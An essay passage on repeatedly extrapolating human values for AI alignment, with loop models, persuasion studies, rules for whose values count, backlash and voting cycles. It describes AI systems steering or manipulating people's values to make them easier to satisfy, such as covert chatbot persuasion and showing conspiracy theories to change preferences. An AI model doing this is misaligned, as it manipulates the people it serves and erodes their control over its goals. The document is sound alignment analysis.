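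The incentive is much stronger in an example from Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). The chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but a random mixture of 50% and a slightly higher figure is right on average. This mixture also has the largest average squared error of any forecast in the example, about 0.25, because the event remains as unpredictable as a coin toss. Forecasting 0% or 100% reduces the error to 0.01 by making almost every case turn out the same way. Perdomo concludes that good social prediction may require steering outcomes as well as predicting them accurately. An AI that steered people's values to reduce its own error would be rewarded for making those values uniform.

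A value-serving scheme therefore needs a standard that does not depend on how well the target matches the people it has shaped. One candidate is legitimate value change, by routes such as learning and argument that people could endorse, but k does not measure it. Suppose one AI brings people from 30 to 20 by giving them better evidence and letting them argue about it, and another does it by keeping the best counterarguments out of schools. If a, s and m are the same, the two loops produce the same numbers at every run, and both populations end up fully agreeing with their AI.

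## Estimating how far the AI's actions change the people it reads

To predict how a loop will behave, a designer has to estimate the influence share, m, which is the fraction of the gap to the target that people close between runs. Comparing two surveys is not enough, because people's values also change for reasons unrelated to the AI, and an average can move without anyone changing their mind. A designer also needs to know whether the AI changed people deliberately or as a side effect, since an AI with a reason to change people will look for better ways to do it.

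### Four ways a population changes

The most obvious way the AI can change people is by persuading those already alive, and persuasion includes much more than open argument. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people often form their preferences while answering a question. People view a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. After a choice, they tend to value the option they chose more, mainly if their preference was weak beforehand. Asking the base population what it values can therefore change its values slightly, before the AI has acted on anything.

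Upbringing and institutions form a second channel. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions they grew up in, and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. An AI that ends poverty or runs the schools changes people's values this way even if it never tries to persuade adults.

These two channels can be combined in a simple sum. Let r be the fraction of the base population that is new since the last run, p the fraction of the gap that the average survivor closes, and q the fraction by which newcomers are closer to the target than the population they join. If the people who died held average values, then

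m = (1 − r)p + r·q

Suppose that 15% of the population is new after ten years, that survivors close 2% of the gap and that newcomers start 40% closer. Then m is 0.017 + 0.06 = 0.077, and newcomers account for more than three quarters of it. If the target stays the same for thirty years, 21% of the gap closes, although most adults have hardly changed.

The third channel is who is born and who counts. Suppose a population averages 30 and the target is 20. If a new rule excludes the tenth of the population whose own average is 75, the average of the rest is 25. Half of the gap has closed, so m is 0.5, even though nobody has changed their mind. Birth rates can shift the average in the same way, but more slowly. If half the population averages 10 and the other half 50, and the first group grows to 62.5% of the total, the overall average again falls from 30 to 25. Arbital would let one run decide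 who belongs to the base population of the next, so that run could directly affect m.

Finally, an AI could alter brains or genes. Drugs, implants and gene editing might bring p or q close to 1 within a single interval. They could also change the responsiveness, s, because they affect how a person would reflect as well as what the person now wants. If later generations had no capacity for aggression, some present arguments about war and self-defence would mean very little to the people whose values were being extrapolated. People can undo the effects of persuasion through further argument, but after a change to everyone's genes there may be nobody left to argue for the earlier values.

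### Change that would have happened anyway

The equations in the previous section assume that only the AI moves people. Adding a term n for change that would happen in any case gives

next x = x + n + m(v − x)

Suppose people start at 30, the target is 20, and they reach 26 by the next run, closing 40% of the gap. If a similar population outside the AI's reach moved from 30 to 27 over the same years, 3 of the 4 points of change belong to n, and m is 0.1 rather than 0.4. With s = 0.2, the loop factor k is 0.92 rather than 0.68, so a deviation takes about eight runs to halve instead of two.

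Background change also affects where the loop settles. If n is the same at every run, the fixed point becomes (a + n/m)/(1 − s), so m no longer cancels out. In the earlier example with a = 16 and s = 0.2, people settled at 20 however strong the AI's influence was. With a steady outside push of 1 point per run, they settle at 22.5 if m is 0.5 and at 45 if m is 0.05. In the second case the target is 25, so people stay 20 points away from it permanently. Reducing the AI's influence gives more weight to other influences, such as advertisers or demagogues, which may be no better.

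To separate n from m, a designer needs a comparison group. The AI could introduce a new service in some regions several years before others, and researchers could compare how values change in each. But people move between regions, talk to one another and read the same news, so the AI's influence will soon reach the comparison regions too, making the estimate of m too low.

### What a conversation can change

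Persuasion is the easiest channel to study by experiment. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three that dealt with opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had three weeks' notice and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, moved them 8.3 points further, professional canvassers 6.9, and randomly recruited members of the public 4.7.

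The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the best-prepared debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants showed almost no ability to tell when their partner was making things up.

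Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

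Persuasion also depends on people having the conversation at all. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the larger shift faded as quickly as the one in the British experiments, about 3 points would remain after ten months.

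Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) similarly argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is more reassuring about chatbots than about an AI that teaches classes, gives medical advice and reports the news, because such an AI would have many more occasions to discuss a question openly.

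As a rough calculation, suppose a person starts at 50 and the target is 100. A shift of 12.9 points closes about 26% of the gap, and the 1.9 points left after ten months are about 4% of it. With one such conversation per decade, p would be close to zero. With one every month, between 55% and 67% of the gap would end up closed, if each conversation closed 26% of the remaining gap and its effect faded at the same steady rate. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations add up in this way.

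### From opinions to values

Both studies measured opinions about particular policies. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Someone can change their mind about rent control after learning how it affects rents without changing their values.

The difference matters especially for extrapolation, which is meant to supply the facts that people lack. If a true fact changed someone's opinion, the previous run should already have allowed for it. If a false claim did so, the next run should correct it. In either case, people's stated opinions have changed but the target should not, so s is close to 0 for this kind of change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes such changes from genuine value change, after which a person's preferences are different but no better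 informed than before. Genuine value change carries through the extrapolation to the next target, so a designer most needs to measure this part.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and four with a neutral chatbot. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the cases where the chatbot argued for leniency fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and then to 6.8 at the return visit. For the 26 people with cases where it argued for strictness, the average rose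 from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change significantly, and participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The persistence is striking, but the sample is small and the design has a weakness. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled this out. They also asked how severely the wrongdoers should be punished, and those answers changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. They suggest this is because the chatbot's instructions targeted only the immorality ratings. Participants may also have changed their view of a few cases but kept most of the values behind it.

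Experiments lasting weeks or months cannot measure q, the effect of growing up under a target. The evidence on q comes mostly from surveys that compare generations, whose differences Kanwal and Tran link to economic security and stable institutions. These surveys do not separate the effect of one school system or technology from everything else that changed in the same decades. So the term that contributed most to m in the example above was also the hardest to estimate.

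### When it is easier to change people than to serve them

An AI that cures most cancers may make people less afraid of death and more willing to start forty-year projects. This change is a side effect if the AI would have chosen the same cure even if the cure didn't affect people's values, and steering if the effect on their values is part of the reason for the choice. A survey could give the same m in both cases. But side effects may go in any direction, while steering consistently moves people towards values that are easier to serve.

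An AI could steer people's values without having a hostile goal. Suppose its goal is to arrange the world according to human values, whatever those are. When it studies people to find out what they value, it will discover that their values depend partly on upbringing and surroundings, which its own actions affect. It can then improve the match between the world and those values by changing either one. Changing the values may be easier, especially if people can learn to want something simple, predictable and plentiful. Religions and governments have long tried to reshape people's desires, with mixed success, and an AI could use at least the same methods.

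An agent's usual reason for protecting its goal does not stop an AI from changing the people whose values it serves. In a standard example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by his present values. The pill would change Gandhi's goal, whereas an AI that changes people's values still has the goal of serving those values. Similarly, someone who wants to dress fashionably can buy new clothes every year without giving up that aim. If they could also decide what was in fashion, they might as well choose something cheap and comfortable.

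The AI's incentive to change people depends on which date's values its goal refers to. If it judges future outcomes by the values people will hold at the time, it can raise its score by changing those values. Changing people gains it nothing directly if it judges everything by a target fixed at the start. In a scheme with repeated runs, the target is fixed only until the next run. An AI that serves only the current target can expect the next run to give it a different one, unless people's values produce the same target again. It therefore has a reason to preserve or change people's values so that they do.

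### Scoring an action by two sets of values

One remedy is to state in the goal whose values apply. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that can judge outcomes at one time from the viewpoint of people at another. If a system recomputes human values at every time step, it can score each action twice, by the values people hold now and by those they would hold afterwards. The difference between the two scores is the part of the gain that comes from having changed people, and a filter can reject actions where it is large.

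The scores below are invented. Doing nothing scores 50 either way.

| Action | Score by present values | Score by later values | Gain from changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build hospitals | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| Train people to want less | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Make university free | 52 | 70 | 18 |

Without a filter, an AI that uses later values trains people to want less. With a filter that allows a gain of at most 5 from changed values, it builds hospitals. The filter also rejects free university, because most of the benefit of education is apparent only to people who have had it, and the calculation treats this the same way as indoctrination. The filter does not bring m down to zero, because it allows the hospitals to change people's values considerably as long as the change does little to raise the score.

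Someone also has to check the estimates. Hibbard imagines a company whose electronic companions talk to everybody and whose central AI learns from them how ideas and influence spread through society. Its model of society would be too complex for any human to understand. An AI would need something like that model to predict people's later values, so those who set the filter would have to rely on the AI's own estimate of how much it was changing people.

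### Eight rules for whose values count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same choice more generally. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from one state to another and each step earns a reward. It adds θ, a person's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects how the person judges events. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same event can therefore be worth 10 to someone this year and −10 next year.

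The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. If the AI scores each step by Bob's rating at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore show them to him, against his initial wishes.

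Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible cognitive states, no chance events and no way back from the second state to the first. If the long-run average reward is higher in the second state than it could ever be in the first, an AI that maximises reward as people feel it at the time will cause the switch, provided that it plans far enough ahead. Suppose people would rate their lives at 60 a year with their present values and 65 with new ones, and that the transition would lower their ratings by 100 in total. The gain of 5 a year would make up for that loss after 20 years. An AI that counts only the ten years until the next run would not cause the switch, but planning over a short period has its own dangers. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because users lose trust later.

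They then compare eight rules for deciding which values to use when judging the AI's actions. The table shows each rule applied to Bob, starting from the state in which he does not want to see conspiracy theories.

| Rule | Values that judge each step | What the AI does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His values at that step | Influences him, given three steps or more | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
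| Final | His values at the end | Influences him, even with one step | Ignores what he thought earlier |
| Initial | His values at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in his first values, good or bad |
| Natural shifts | The values he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time | His values at that step, which must develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost everything |
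| Myopic | His values at that step, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Less capable, and still open to clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of values chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values he could come to hold | Leaves him alone | May permit only inaction |

Under the last rule, the AI can choose only from plans that every version of Bob considers at least as good as doing nothing. Among those plans, it must pick one that it could not improve for one version without making it worse for another.

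Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition under the privileged rule because it selects one idealised set of values. Acting on such a set can move people away from it. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his AI encourages him and he becomes one, he will hate it. In the loop, m is negative here because serving the target increases the gap. With m = −0.2 and s = 0.2, k is 1.16, so deviations grow by 16% per run even though s is well below 1.

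Re-reading people's values at intervals may not solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the first reading, the initial rule keeps him one, and at the next reading he asks for more of the same.

None of the eight rules works everywhere. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either restrict the AI to actions that are clearly an improvement whichever values one judges by, which often leaves it with nothing to do, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The model doesn't contain enough information to make that decision. If we replace the conspiracy theories with a demanding mathematics course that Bob dreads and later loves, every number in the model stays the same, but many people would want the AI to go ahead.

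### Which changes to accept

A designer who chooses to judge the AI's influence needs a test. Nora Ammann's 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that an AI should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. Ammann judges a change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it along the way, regardless of whether the new values are good.

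Suppose three people come to love jazz. The first suspects that jazz has something valuable she can't yet hear, goes to concerts for weeks and gradually learns to hear it. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. The first change is legitimate and the second is not, although both people end up with the same taste. The third keeps watching jazz videos because a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting them. He could have stopped at any time, but he did not choose the direction in which his taste changed, and the algorithm may exploit habits that make stopping harder. Much of an AI's everyday influence would probably resemble this third case.

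There are difficult cases on both sides of this distinction. If a patient freely takes an antidepressant and it changes their personality in a way nobody predicted, they chose the drug but not the change. Other changes may be worth making even though they cannot be stopped halfway. People also absorb the values of almost every group they join, usually without deciding to, and few feel harmed by this.

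One way to apply the test to repeated runs is to split m into legitimate and illegitimate parts and remove the illegitimate part from the next run's input. If people moved 4 points towards the target and 1 point came from manipulation, the next run would treat them as having moved only 3. This works only if the effects are additive. Someone manipulated into distrusting doctors may later honestly reach many conclusions based on that distrust, and subtracting 1 point would not undo them.

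The test suits persuasion well because an adult can walk away, although Teng's participants could hardly decide to resist an influence they had not noticed. It fits some other channels much less well. Children do not direct their own upbringing, and a person whose genes were edited before birth had no earlier values from which to accept or refuse the change. When a rule alters who counts, nobody's values change, so there is no process to judge. For upbringing, one could ask instead whether the adults it produces can question what they learned and leave the institutions that taught them. But a school that teaches people to ask questions can still determine which questions occur to them.

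### The people who would have existed without the AI

The natural-shifts rule would be simpler. It removes all of the AI's influence, good and bad, by extrapolating people as they would have been without the AI. The input would then not depend on what the AI had done, so the AI could gain nothing by trying to steer it, and m would effectively be zero.

"Without it" is hard to define. If the baseline is a world where humanity banned advanced AI, its people are more cautious than we are, because they agreed to the ban. If the AI exists in the baseline but tries to have no effect, somebody must specify how it behaves. Chess programs changed how people play and think about chess merely by being available, and an AI that could cure diseases but refused to would affect people's values by refusing. Each definition leads to a different population, and an AI that helps choose between them regains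 some of the control that the baseline was supposed to remove.

The baseline world becomes harder to reconstruct over time. Within a few decades, most young people there would be people who were never born in our world, and the AI would have to invent the technologies and arguments they live with. Errors would build up, as in any long forecast, and because these people do not exist, nobody could survey them to correct the errors.

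Records of what people valued just before the AI arrived could serve as an anchor, since they at least describe real people. But those people had thought little about editing their children's genes or copying their minds into computers, so their views on such questions were mostly first reactions. Going back further, to a supposedly natural human condition, does not help, because hunter-gatherer societies differed widely and had even less reason to think about these questions.

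Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but still consider it useful for analysing influence, and they recommend extra caution where nobody can define it. Inaction is also easier to defend as a baseline over short periods. If one region receives an AI tutor in 2040 and a similar one has to wait until 2045, the second gives researchers a real, if imperfect, picture of the first without the tutor, which they can use to estimate the tutor's influence over those five years. This comparison cannot show what values a whole civilisation would hold after a century without AI.

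## Why successive runs can swing back and forth

In the simple model, successive runs swing back and forth when the loop factor, k, is negative, so each run overshoots the fixed point. This can happen because people's wants reverse, because people resent the target, or because the AI relies on old data. Majority voting can also make the target cycle, even if nobody's values change. These causes leave different evidence, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

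### Wants that reverse once people get what they want

The muddled wish in Yudkowsky's banana example leads to a cycle if the AI re-runs the extrapolation after each action, even though it reads the person correctly every time. At the first run, the person has no banana and wants one, so the AI delivers it. At the second, the person has a banana and doesn't want it, so the AI takes it away. The third run then starts where the first did.

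Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a more serious case. Someone who marries will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish they were single, but if they stay single, they will have lower standards and wish they were married. The married person might rate marriage at −2 and single life at 0, while the single person might rate marriage at 8 and single life at 6. Another of Bykvist's examples has three possible lives and produces a longer cycle. A person living life 1 would rank life 3 highest, in life 3 they would rank life 2 highest, and in life 2 they would rank life 1 highest. An AI that always moved them to the life they currently ranked highest would take them from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1, although their ranking is consistent at every moment.

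Extrapolation should remove some of these reversals, because a well-informed single person would know how they would feel once married. Bykvist argues that this works only if the wish is conditional on the person still having it later, as when someone wants to be married only if they would still value it afterwards. It fails for ideals, because a person who considers marriage sacred wants it regardless of how they would later feel, just as someone can want to be honest in ten years even if they have stopped caring about honesty by then.

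Bykvist's solution is to ask how much each life would appeal to the person living it. In the marriage example, married life scores −2 and single life scores 6, so single life is better, whichever life the person is in now. This ends the cycle if we can compare how strongly two possible selves feel. But if an AI can also shape those selves, this method, like the real-time rule, rewards it for making people easy to please.

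To detect a reversal, the AI could deliver the result to half of the population first. If the two halves then want opposite things on the same day, their wants depend on what they have, because a general change of fashion would affect both halves.

### Backlash against the target

People may also move away from a target because they resent it or think it has gone too far. This alone does not make a loop swing, because if the target stays on the same side of people as they retreat, the gap just grows. The loop swings only if the next target moves to people's new position and they react against it there too.

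Suppose people are content at 50 and each target equals the values the AI last read. For every point the target is above or below 50, people move 0.8 points to the other side of 50. Starting from 60, they move to 42, then 56.4, then 44.9, and the swings die out. If they move 1.2 points instead, they go from 60 to 38, then 64.4, then 32.7, and the swings grow.

Political scientists have measured something similar in democracies. In their "thermostatic" model, the public wants less of a policy when government does too much and more when it does too little, much as people adjust the heating in a room. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Thermostat*, tested this on decades of American surveys. On 20 of 21 issues that regularly divide the two parties, opinion moved on average away from the president's party, and about half of these movements were statistically significant. On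 economic policy, opinion moved about 0.8 points a year, or 6 points over two presidential terms. On ten issues without a steady party divide, such as space research and crime prevention, there was no significant movement away from the president's party.

Coggins and colleagues think that most people don't follow policy closely and instead infer its direction from who is in power. Barack Obama's health care law used an idea from the conservative Heritage Foundation and resembled a plan by the Republican Mitt Romney, yet people saw it as liberal because a Democratic president had proposed it. If people judged an AI's targets the same way, changing the content of those targets might not reduce the backlash. Opinion would move away from whatever people associated with the AI, even in areas where the AI had not yet acted.

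This kind of swing can occur even when preferences are fixed. Coggins and colleagues imagine a scale on which 0 is the most government and 100 the least, with one party at 30 and the other at 70. A third of voters want a policy below 30, a third want one between 30 and 70, and a third want one above 70. Only 33% of voters ask for more government when the party at 30 governs, but 67% do when the party at 70 governs, because the middle third joins them. An AI that could choose only between these two policies and followed the majority's request for "more" or "less" would switch at every run. If it instead asked people how much government they wanted, it would get the same answers each time.

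### Corrections based on old data

Suppose the AI finds in one run that young adults are more timid than they would like to be, and it changes the schools to make pupils bolder. The adults in the next run left school before the change, so the AI finds the same timidity and changes the schools again. When pupils taught under both changes grow up, the adult population becomes reckless.

Let d(t) be the deviation from the fixed point at run t, and let g be the fraction of the deviation that the AI tries to remove. If its data are one run old, then

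d(t+1) = d(t) − g·d(t−1)

To solve this, suppose that the deviation is multiplied by some number λ at each run. Substituting gives λ² − λ + g = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4g)) / 2

If g is at most 1/4, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the deviation fades without repeated swings. At exactly 1/4, both solutions equal 1/2, a borderline case that *Iterative oscillation tests for difference equations with several non-monotone arguments* (2016) works through. If g is above 1/4, the formula contains the square root of a negative number, so the deviation swings back and forth. The size of the swings is multiplied by √g each run, so they grow if g is above 1.

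The table starts with a deviation of 1 at both the present and the previous run.

| Correction | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Run 7 | Run 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1.2, current data | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| g = 0.25, old data | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| g = 0.6, old data | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.32 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
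| g = 1.2, old data | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

With current data, a correction of 1.2 multiplies the deviation by −0.2 each run, so the deviation disappears almost at once. The same correction produces swings that grow by about 10% a run if the data is one run old. In the second run of the last row, for example, people have already passed the fixed point, but the AI is still responding to their earlier position and so pushes them further away.

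The number of runs in a full swing also helps to identify a delay. Simple overshooting takes people to the opposite side at every run, so a full swing takes two runs. When a delay of one run causes the swing, it takes six runs if g is 1 and more if g is smaller.

The longer the delay, the smaller the correction must be for the loop to settle. Matsunaga gives the general condition in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*. If the data are L runs old, the loop settles only if g is between 0 and 2cos(Lπ/(2L + 1)). The upper limit is 2 with current data, 1 for a delay of one run, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five. Running the extrapolation more often can therefore make the loop unstable if the delay is a fixed number of years. For example, if schooling takes ten years to show its effects, a correction of 0.6 settles when the runs are ten years apart. With a run every two years, the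 delay is five runs, and the same correction produces growing swings.

Delay and backlash can reinforce each other. *The hipster effect* (Touboul, 2014) models people who choose between two styles. The mainstream follows the majority, hipsters oppose it, and everyone learns about other people's choices late. Hipsters remain divided between the styles when the delay is short, but when it is long they all adopt the rare style, discover too late that it has become common, and switch together. If everyone is a hipster and the model's sensitivity to small majorities is 2, Touboul's equations imply that an even split becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 0.6 of the average time between one person's changes of style. Hipsters can also switch together without any delay if they strongly oppose the mainstream while the mainstream copies them.

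### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose the AI can spend a large surplus on longer lives (A), settling space (B) or restoring wild nature (C). Three equal groups rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If the current target is A, two groups prefer C. Once the AI adopts C, two groups prefer B, and once it adopts B, two groups prefer A. If each run adopts whatever a majority prefers to the current target, the target cycles endlessly from A to C to B and back to A.

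Every step wins by two to one, and nobody's values change. The voting rule causes the cycle, which a designer could see by keeping each person's full ranking. A designer who kept only the totals might wrongly conclude that the public was indecisive.

A series of majority decisions can also make everyone worse off. If we add an option D, a wasteful version of A that everyone ranks just below A, majorities still prefer C to A and B to C. Two groups also prefer D to B, so three majority decisions can lead from A to D, even though everyone prefers A.

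This problem can arise even without carefully chosen rankings. McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) covers options that differ in two or more respects, which we can picture as points on a map. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. Unless some point can defeat or tie with every other, which almost never happens, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, however extreme. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends the result to a much wider range of preferences.

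In practice, it is hard for a series of majority votes to move the outcome far from the centre. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, measure how hard using the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If the yolk's radius is r, one majority vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from its centre. Reaching a distance of 30r therefore takes at least 15 votes, or 150 years with a run every decade, and the fastest routes go back and forth across the map. In contrast, two votes are enough to reach any point closer to the centre than the present one. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of voters' ideal points, so most plausible procedures should end near the centre.

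Moving the outcome far from its starting point also requires someone to put the right proposals to the vote in the right order. A human chairman would need unusual powers to do this, but an AI that generates the candidate targets for each run would already have them.

### Requiring strong agreement

Coherent extrapolated volition would not follow the cycle above, because it acts on strong agreement that meets little opposition rather than on a majority vote. Yudkowsky wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create. When two groups want to replace A with C, the third would strongly oppose the change, because it ranks A first and C last.

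Requiring a larger majority would not be enough to stop the cycle. With ten options and ten equal groups whose rankings rotate in the same way, every step round the cycle has 90% support. Counting the strength of preferences ends the cycle. If each place in a ranking counts as one unit, nine groups gain one unit each from a step and the tenth loses nine, so the gains and losses cancel. More generally, if each person gives every option a fixed score and the rule adds up the scores, the totals put the options in a single order. The process then cannot cycle unless the scores change.

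Successive runs often get stuck instead of cycling. In the three-group example, all three options have the same total, so whichever is in place first stays there, even though two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative. This gives people a reason to fight over the first target, a conflict Yudkowsky hoped to avoid. A similar worry about getting stuck led him to withdraw his first rules about agreement.

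But people who disagree about which outcome they want can still agree on what to prevent or on a procedure for choosing. All three groups would oppose a move from A to D, and even Yudkowsky's first rules required less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to bring one about. The groups might also agree to divide the surplus into thirds or take turns. Taking turns could produce the same sequence as the majority cycle, but people would have chosen it and could plan for it. Whether requiring strong agreement leads to a standstill therefore depends on whether people can agree on a procedure, and the 2004 proposal does not guarantee that they would.

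### Moving part of the way

For swings caused by overshooting, the simplest remedy is to adopt only part of each new result. Let w be the weight on the new run, so that the AI aims for a point that is a fraction w of the way from people's present values to the new target. People's deviation would have been multiplied by k, but now a share 1 − w of it stays as it was and only a share w responds. The new factor is

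(1 − w) + w·k = 1 − w(1 − k)

If k is −1.2, the swings grow by 20% a run. Blending the new result equally with people's present values (w = 0.5) changes the factor to −0.1, so the deviation almost disappears after one run. Blending the new result with the previous target instead also works but can be slower. For example, with a responsiveness of −3.4 and an influence share of 0.5, which give the same k of −1.2, the swings shrink by about half per run. For delayed corrections, partial adoption multiplies g by w. If g is 1.2, a weight of 0.5 reduces it to 0.6, so the swings shrink instead of growing, and a weight of 0.2 reduces it to 0.24, which prevents repeated swings.

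The drawback is that the AI responds more slowly when the new result is right. Suppose a run correctly finds that the AI should end a harmful practice, and later runs agree. With w = 0.5, half of the harm remains after the first run and a quarter after the second. With w = 0.1, it takes about seven runs to halve the harm. If the runs are ten years apart, the delay causes as much harm as one more decade of the original practice with w = 0.5, and nine more decades with w = 0.1. One way to limit this harm would be to follow Yudkowsky's distinction between preventing and steering, and adopt warnings in full but instructions only in part.

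Choosing w also requires an estimate of k. The best weight is 1/(1 − k), which is about 0.45 when k is −1.2. If k is actually 0.6, the loop would settle without partial adoption, and with a weight of 0.5 a deviation takes 3.1 runs to halve instead of 1.4. If k is above 1, partial adoption slows the divergence but does not stop it.

Partial adoption can also hide a reversal. If the AI gives bananas to half of the population, the people who have them will want to get rid of them and the others will want some. If the AI grants both wishes at every run, the share of people with bananas stays at 50%, but each person alternates between having bananas and not having them.

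For majority decisions, the nearest equivalent is a limit on how far the target can move in one run. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect for a yolk with a radius of 1 and a maximum step of 6. At a distance of 2 from the centre, a single vote can move the outcome 2 units further out. At a distance of 10 it can add only about 0.6 units, and at 30, 0.2. The limit keeps the target from moving far from the centre, but the target can still cycle within a smaller area.

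### Telling a swing from a change of mind

After one re-run, a swing and a real change of mind can look the same. Over several runs, a designer can use the test that Coggins and colleagues apply to American presidents, which reverses the sign of the change in opinion whenever the other side was in power and averages the results. Suppose the AI encourages more sharing of wealth for two runs and less for the next two, and support for sharing changes by −3, −2, +2 and +3 points. Reversing the last two signs gives an average of −2.5, which indicates backlash. If support instead rises by 2 points every time, the average is 0, because opinion is moving steadily whatever the AI does.

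Coggins and colleagues found steady movement of this kind in American support for equal rights for black people, women and gay people. Support rose by roughly four to seven points per decade and did not reverse when the presidency changed hands. They call this "absolute" change, as opposed to "relative" change, in which people want more or less of something depending on how much they already have. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, attribute much of the absolute change to younger generations replacing older ones. On issues that follow the thermostatic pattern, opinion moves up and down but after fifty years is roughly where it started. A designer should therefore check whether people born later hold different views, as well as whether the average has moved.

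Asking people how much they want and not just whether they want more or less makes relative change easier to recognise. But question wording does not explain the whole difference. Many questions about equal rights asked whether the government should do more or less, and the answers still showed a steady trend.

Several runs in the same direction do not establish a lasting trend. With a delay of one run and g close to 1, a swing can move in one direction for three runs before turning back, which would be thirty years in a scheme that runs once a decade. A trend that has lasted for generations can also give way to a different pattern. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* reports that American attitudes to racial inequality shifted during Donald Trump's presidency and after the murder of George Floyd, and that the trend has been different since 2021. It suggests that opinion on race and immigration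 may now be following the thermostatic pattern.

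## How steps that each look right can lead somewhere people would reject

A trend in values that lasts for generations is not always progress. Repeated extrapolation can move people's values a long way without any oscillation. Each run changes their values slightly, they approve of the change, and the next run starts from the new values. After enough runs, they may hold values that would have appalled the first population. The record will show majority support for every change, whether or not people have grown wiser.

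### From altruism to the end of life

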